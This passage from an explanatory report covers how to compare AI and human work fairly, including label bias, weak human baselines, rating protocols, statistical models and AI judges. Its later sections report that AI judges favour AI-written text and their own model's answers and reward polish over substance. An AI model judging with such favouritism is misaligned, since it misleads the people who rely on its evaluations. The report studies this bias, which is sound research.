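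The same reasoning doesn't work when raters prefer the human work. A labelled win rate of 45% for the AI could mean that the human work is better, or that the AI has a small lead and the bias hides it. Few evaluators have grounds for setting a limit on the size of the bias, but such a limit would narrow the range of ambiguous results. For example, if the bias were never more than 0.28, any labelled win rate below 43% would mean that the human work really was better.

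This one-sided inference also requires that nothing else favours the AI. In the law professors' comparisons, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, which adds 0.64 to the log-odds. If an AI answer were no better than the human one but that much longer, and raters rewarded length itself, the AI would win 59% of comparisons even after a label bias of 0.28 against it. An evaluator who considered only the label would conclude that the AI's true lead was even larger.

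Salinas and colleagues checked whether the professors who wrote the best answers were less impressed by AI answers, and found no clear trend. This makes it less likely that the AI won only because weaker judges preferred its answers. But all the professors, good and bad judges alike, could still have been swayed by surface features such as polish or length.

AI judges can favour AI work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compares the marks that GPT-4o and a human examining committee gave to AI-written answers in a Polish legal exam. The two roughly agreed about style and language, but GPT-4o gave much higher marks for legal substance. Its feedback dealt mostly with surface features, which suggests that it missed legal faults, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which marker was wrong. If such a judge prefers AI work to human work, the AI's true advantage may be smaller than it appears,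 or absent.

Sponsors can also bias ratings in the AI's favour. The Spanish physicians who preferred labelled AI discharge reports were rating a tool whose developers employed some of the study's authors. If the raters sensed which result the organisers hoped for, the AI's real lead could be smaller than it looked, even if the label counted against it. Inferring that the real lead is larger requires an argument that the total bias favours the human side, which is much harder to make than an argument about labels alone.

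### Weak and hurried human baselines

An AI's quality advantage depends on which people it is compared with, and changing those people can shift the estimate more than removing rater bias. Comparing the AI with the best of the 16 law professors instead of the average one cuts its win rate from 75% to 49%. That lowers the log-odds by 1.16, about four times the effect of the readers' label bias. Part of that difference is luck, because the professor who ranked first was probably lucky as well as good.

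Physicians' working conditions also affect the comparison. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested an AI system called MAI-DxO and 21 physicians on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each started with a brief description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. The physicians could not use search engines or other outside resources, because they might have found the published answers online. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The physicians diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly, compared with 41% for the best physician and 81.9% for the standard version of MAI-DxO.

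The version published in *Science* in October 2026 included a stronger baseline, physicians who could use textbooks and web searches. They were right 36% of the time, compared with 22% for physicians without reference materials and 83% for the AI, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") (Park [박], 2026). The report's subheading used the 22% figure to say the tool was 3.7 times as accurate as doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) said it was more than twice as accurate, which is consistent with the 36% figure.

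The odds of a correct diagnosis were twice as high with reference materials as without them. A label bias of 0.28 changes the odds of a preference by a factor of 1.3. The AI would still have led after either change. But the physicians were generalists, and Park relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams usually handle such cases in hospitals. The question of whether to compare the AI with a single physician or a whole hospital team also appears in the 2025 paper.

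*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, advises against comparing human and AI answers to its open questions because law students write concisely under strict time limits that don't apply to the models. The AI judges' scores also matched experts' opinions less well for human answers, because the judging instructions were mainly meant for AI answers.

A baseline can also be harder to beat than it looks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build working AI agents to a business user's requirements. Two people attempted each task, with a suggested limit of four hours and permission to use Claude Opus 4.8, which also built the AI's agents. The AI trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks. But if all the attempts were equally good on average, the better of two human attempts would beat a single AI attempt about two-thirds of the time. The AI's score was the average of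 three successful builds, which favours the AI if other builds failed. Because the people could use AI, the result doesn't show how well either side would do alone.

### What studies fail to report

Readers can allow for a weak human baseline only if they know the conditions people worked under. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests of how well AI answers questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original tests may have been well run, but other researchers can't repeat them or judge how hard the conditions were.

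To measure how much these details matter, Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions from ten of the tests. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the first score and six beat the second. The questions had correct answers, so rater bias played no part.

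One test, which asks about small details in large images, had a published human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even under the easier conditions and with just two answers to choose from. They couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. Without a description of the original conditions, we can't tell which score is the fairer baseline.

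Reporting on safety tests is also patchy. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers should give the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or explain why there is no baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and none included all of them.

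### What the errors cost

Suppose a developer or regulator plans to require extra safeguards once an AI system matches professionals at a risky task, defined as a 50% win rate. If raters see true labels and have a bias of 0.28 in log-odds against the AI, the measured win rate won't reach 50% until the blind win rate is about 57%. The resulting delay depends on how fast AI improves. If the blind win rate rises from 50% to 60% in six months, its log-odds rise by 0.41, and the safeguards come about four months late. If some raters always choose the work labeled human, the measured win rate might never reach a higher threshold. With 13.7% of such raters, it can't reach 90%.

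Underestimating AI can also waste people's time. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which people who underrate an AI system put too much time into each project and gain less than they could from more capable systems. The model doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

Overestimating AI can lead an employer to replace people too early. Suppose an AI's reports would win 45% of comparisons with the staff's on merit, but are one standard deviation longer. If raters reward length as strongly as the law professors' choices suggest, the AI's win rate rises to about 61%. The error grows if the staff's reports were rushed, because the employer would be comparing the AI with work that the staff would not normally hand in. A hospital could make a similar mistake with the diagnosis study if it treats a win over generalists as evidence about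 specialists. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should better show whether the tool is ready for use.

Regulators and employers need opposite margins of safety. If raters saw which work was the AI's, a measured win rate of 45% could correspond to a true rate of 52%, so a regulator worried about a dangerous capability might act as if the AI had already reached parity. An employer with the same result has no comparable reason to assume a higher rate, and should first check whether length, polish or a weak baseline inflated the 45%.

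## How should a fair comparison be run?

Regulators and employers need different margins of safety, but both need a result that doesn't depend on who judged the work. Careful design can prevent some distortions and measure others.

### A protocol in eight steps

1. Fix the question and the analysis in advance. The plan should state which people the AI is up against, how much time they get, how ties count and which result is the main one. An evaluator who leaves these choices open can later pick the version that gives the most pleasing answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, recommends reporting a plan before the test, along with readiness checks that outsiders can verify. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating whether the test is large enough to detect the difference of interest.

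2. Recruit separate authors and judges. People who write for the human side want it to do well, even when they are judging a colleague's work. The authors also need realistic time and tools, because a rushed baseline can distort a result more than biased judges do.

3. Bar judges from their own items. If experts are too scarce to form two groups, the same people can write and judge, but never on the same task.

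4. Randomize the order. Some judges favour whatever comes first or second. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reports that one AI model picked the first of two texts only 11% of the time in one set of comparisons, while another picked it 92% of the time in a different set.

5. Hide the source. This means removing names and file details, and setting a common length and format before anyone starts work, although matching the style too closely can remove part of the quality.

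6. Collect quality ratings before source guesses. A rater who has just guessed that a machine wrote something will have that in mind when scoring it. The guesses are still needed for calculating a blinding index, and raters shouldn't be able to change their scores after making them.

7. Include items of known quality. The evaluator can plant the same error in a human piece and an AI piece to see whether judges excuse it in one of them, or repeat a comparison without warning. In *Video2World* (2026), a test of AI systems that turn videos into interactive scenes, raters gave the same answer in only 8 of 12 repeated comparisons.

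8. Disclose pay and interests. Readers need to know who funded the work, how the judges earned their fee, and whether any of them are co-authors. The details that *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires about the people in a human baseline, such as their qualifications, are just as useful for judges.

### Record summaries written by doctors and GPT-4

The 2025 study *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* followed several of these steps. Seven primary care doctors in England each wrote ten simulated patient records. A different doctor and GPT-4 then each summarised the record in about 100 words, following the same instructions. Three doctors who had written neither the record nor the summary rated both unlabelled summaries and guessed whether a clinician or an AI had written each one.

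The doctors' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's averaged 7.00. The raters hadn't written any of the summaries they scored, so the own-work effect can't explain the 0.39-point lead. But they guessed the source correctly 89.8% of the time, so the blinding had largely failed. Readers would have had no reason to doubt the blinding without those guesses. The raters attributed 91.4% of the doctors' summaries to a clinician and 7.6% of GPT-4's, a gap of 83.8 percentage points. If believing that a clinician wrote a summary raised its score by just 0.47 points, that would account for the whole lead (0.39 ÷ 0.838).

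The raters may also have had good reasons for their preference. They agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of ratings for the doctors and 40.5% for GPT-4, although GPT-4 left out important information less often. The doctors typically spent seven minutes reading a record before summarising it, which a ten-minute appointment rarely allows. Their summaries were therefore probably better than those written in everyday practice.

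All seven doctors both wrote and judged summaries, had trained together for the task, and co-wrote the paper. Using outside judges would have removed those shared interests. It would also have allowed a test of the effect of false labels, which wouldn't work on co-authors because they would know about the deception.

### Adding a labelled arm

Blind ratings estimate quality, but they don't show how much labels would have influenced these raters. To measure that, the evaluator can randomly assign more raters to judge the same pairs with either true or swapped labels. The label effect is half the difference between the two groups' log-odds of preferring the human work. Evaluators have to measure it in each study because it varies so much between settings.

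Each rater should belong to only one group, since someone who saw both kinds of label could work out the purpose of the test. Haverals and Martin also left any mention of AI out of the blind group's instructions and had all three groups judge every exercise.

A study needs about 200 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the 13.7 points found between true and swapped labels. Many studies of professionals can't collect that many. A smaller arm is still useful if its confidence interval rules out a label effect big enough to reverse the main result.

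Swapping labels deceives the raters, and the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. The code also requires researchers to explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. Haverals and Martin had approval from Princeton's ethics board, and their participants gave informed consent.

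When debriefing raters, researchers should explain which labels were false, what the true sources were and why the study needed the deception. Members of a small profession talk to one another, so it is safer to debrief everyone together after the last rating. Some raters may be embarrassed to learn that they preferred an AI's work, as several of the fiction writers were, so it helps to promise not to publish individual choices. Falsely labelled medical or legal documents must never reach a real patient or client, so the study should use invented or closed cases.

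An evaluator who won't deceive raters can use just two groups, one blind and one shown the true labels, as Zhang and Gosline did. Warning raters that some labels may be false is more honest than saying nothing, but they may then ignore all the labels.

### Why 200 judgments are not 200 observations

Suppose one lawyer compares 200 pairs of contracts and prefers the AI's version in 110. This is fairly good evidence of that lawyer's taste, but poor evidence of what lawyers in general prefer. A standard formula shows how much information is lost when the same people judge repeatedly:

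*design effect = 1 + (judgments per rater − 1) × ρ*

*effective number of judgments = actual number ÷ design effect*

Here ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to repeated verdicts by AI models, but it works in the same way for people. If ρ is 0.1, a modest correlation, 200 judgments are worth the following:

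| Raters | Judgments each | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.9 | 69 |
| 5 | 40 | 4.9 | 41 |
| 1 | 200 | 20.9 | 10 |

For a win rate of 55%, the margin of error is about 7 points with 200 independent judgments and 15 points with five raters. A study with only one rater can't estimate ρ, because it has nobody to compare that rater with.

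Judgments of the same item are also correlated, because a weak human report tends to lose no matter who judges it. Miller describes the same problem in AI tests that ask several questions about one passage. In one reading test, accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error.

A *mixed model* allows for raters and items together:

*score = average + AI effect + rater's severity + item's difficulty + rater's own leaning towards AI + noise*

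*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of AI counselling, used a model that adjusted separately for each evaluator and each transcript, which accounts for harsh raters and difficult cases. In a human–AI comparison, it matters more that some raters may prefer AI work and others dislike it. A model that doesn't adjust for each rater's preference can make the average AI effect look too certain.

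Running one analysis by rater and another by item is a common shortcut, but it still doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate, according to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper about brain imaging.

More raters also make scores more consistent. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a worked example using ratings of language learners' replies, in which reliability was 0.69 for one human rater and 0.87 for the average of three. But a panel whose members share a stake in the result can be both reliable and biased.

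### Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

A win rate depends on the opponent. An AI that wins 60% of its comparisons with the best professors may be better than one that wins 70% against the worst. The Bradley–Terry model, which Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, trace to the ranking of sports competitors, deals with this by giving each competitor a strength, λ:

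*chance that A beats B = λ of A ÷ (λ of A + λ of B)*

If the human baseline has a strength of 1, an AI that beats it 75% of the time has a strength of 3, and one that beats it 60% of the time has a strength of 1.5. The first AI should then beat the second 67% of the time (3 ÷ 4.5), even if nobody has compared them directly. The prediction can be wrong if raters value different things in different pairings, because the statistical model puts every competitor on a single scale.

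Published rankings often convert the strengths to points. *ProReviewer* (2026), which compares AI systems that review papers, counts a tie as half a win for each side and uses a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in strength. A 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

Sports statisticians extend the model to allow for home advantage, and a human label can be treated in the same way:

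*log-odds that the AI wins = ln(λ of AI) − ln(λ of human) − label effect*

The label effect is zero for the blind group and changes sign when the labels are swapped, so a single analysis of all three groups can estimate both the quality difference and the label effect.

Aczel and colleagues also allow for careless raters. In their version, a rater judges properly with probability *q* and otherwise chooses at random. If proper judging would favour the better work 75% of the time and *q* is 0.6, the better work wins 65% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5). The method gives more weight to raters whose choices fit the overall pattern, which helps when some raters are inattentive. However, if most raters favour their own profession, it could treat the few impartial ones as careless. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of analysis.

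The margins of error around a ranking can also fail to account for variation among raters. *Video2World* calculated its margins by resampling the videos but not the raters, and states that they apply only to the group of raters it used.

### When blinding is impossible

Some work reveals its source whatever the evaluator does, and sometimes the only people who know a subject well enough to judge the work are those who did the original research. Kirgis and colleagues chose expertise over blinding when they asked researchers to grade an AI's attempt at a question from the researchers' own work. They accepted the risk of bias because outside reviewers often lack the time and expertise to check a finding.

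An evaluator could test whether such graders are harsh towards anything they think an AI wrote by including disguised human work. The evaluator would give the same question, time and budget to a human team that hasn't seen the original paper, then put the team's paper into the AI's format and mix it with the AI papers. If the graders also reject a competent human paper because it "misses the point", that complaint is weak evidence against the AI. The drawback is that someone has to pay for a second human research project. If the graders were told that every paper came from an AI, they should also be debriefed.

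A second panel of specialists who never worked on the question could grade the same papers. If the panels agreed, the original authors' attachment to their own approach probably didn't decide the result. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the authors might be biased or might have noticed something the others missed. Written reasons would help because outsiders can check them, although a claimed mistake in the statistics is easier to check than a complaint about lack of originality.

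Publishing the study's materials lets people outside it repeat the judging. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item, the test conditions, the responses and the scores, not only averages. For a human–AI comparison, the release should also include each anonymous rater's choices, guesses and time spent, and the labels and order the rater saw. Readers could then count ties differently or leave out raters who co-wrote the paper. Evaluators can hold back unpublished research until it appears, but confidential client work may never be suitable for release.

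### Can AI judges replace experts?

AI judges have no careers to protect and can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but they often prefer AI work. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected one-page plans for eight research projects. A graduate student or postdoc wrote one plan for each project, and three AI models from 2025 wrote the others. Four senior physicists and two newer AI models then rated all 32 plans without labels showing who wrote them.

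| Reviewer | AI plans (1–5) | Human plans (1–5) | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.51 | 3.52 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 | +0.88 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 | +0.94 |

The physicists may have been biased too. They guessed the source of each plan before rating it and were right about 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, so they attributed AI plans to an AI 51 percentage points more often than they did human plans. But their reaction to the source could explain their whole disagreement with the AI reviewers only if believing that an AI wrote a plan lowered its score by about 1.8 points, far more than the 0.41-point label effect among psychiatrists. The AI reviewers' preference was strongest for clarity and structure and weakest for the choice of scientific methods, which suggests that they rewarded a polished style.

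In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), blinded experts compared literature reviews in their own fields. They ranked the human drafts first, and when a comparison between an AI draft and a human draft had a clear winner, the AI draft won only 23% of the time. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten. It agreed with another AI judge about 75% of the time but with the experts only 61% of the time, so agreement between AI judges can reflect a shared taste. Showing the judge examples based on expert verdicts and human drafts raised the correlation between its ranking and the experts' from 0.47 to 0.79.

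Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a similar preference in ratings of research hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses 7.30 out of 9 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.20. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so we don't know which group they would have found more novel. But no AI judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure.

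### Do AI judges favour their own model?

Some AI judges also prefer answers from their own model to those from other AI models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 real questions from clinicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. To hold the quality of an answer constant, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

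*rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model*

All eight judges favoured their own model, placing its answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't reliably show which judge is fairest, because a judge has less room to favour its own answers if the other judges also rank them highly. The other judges put Claude Opus 5's answers in about second place on average, so it could move them up by only about one place, and it moved them up by 0.97.

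Hiding the names did not prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it by only 0.09 places. The judges may have been responding to a familiar style, or each model may have written answers that met its own standards for good medicine. The study had no human-written answers, and physicians had not finished checking the judges, so it can't show whose rankings were right.

Żatuchin reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues and detected no preference among AI judges for their own model's text. Five older models, including GPT-4, had written descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chosen between AI and human descriptions. They chose the AI text 1.9 percentage points more often when it was their own, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. Treating the 21,828 choices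 as independent would have made the preference look highly significant, but that would be the same mistake as counting one rater's 200 judgments as 200 independent observations. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

The two results are compatible because Ansari and colleagues used newer models and compared AI answers with one another, whereas the models in Żatuchin's data chose between AI and human text. Some apparent favouritism may also be uncertainty, since a model that gets a question wrong may be unable to tell its wrong answer from a right one and may vote for its own by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by checking how often judges voted for another model's equally wrong answer. Only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference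 remained statistically significant.

In comparisons with human work, the bigger problem is that AI judges share preferences. In Żatuchin's data, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Using a judge from a different company doesn't remove that preference. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the Claude and ChatGPT reviewers both gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans.

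AI judges may still be useful for finding a clear winner among AI systems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), they generally agreed with blinded specialists about the best model, but not about the order of the rest. To use an AI judge in a human–AI comparison, an evaluator could have blinded experts rate a random sample of the same pairs, calculate how much larger the AI's average lead is in the judge's ratings of that sample than in the experts', and subtract that difference from the judge's overall result. In the physics study, that would mean taking about 0.9 points off the AI plans' lead. The corrected result would still include any bias in the experts' ratings, and a new judge or a new kind of task would need a new sample.
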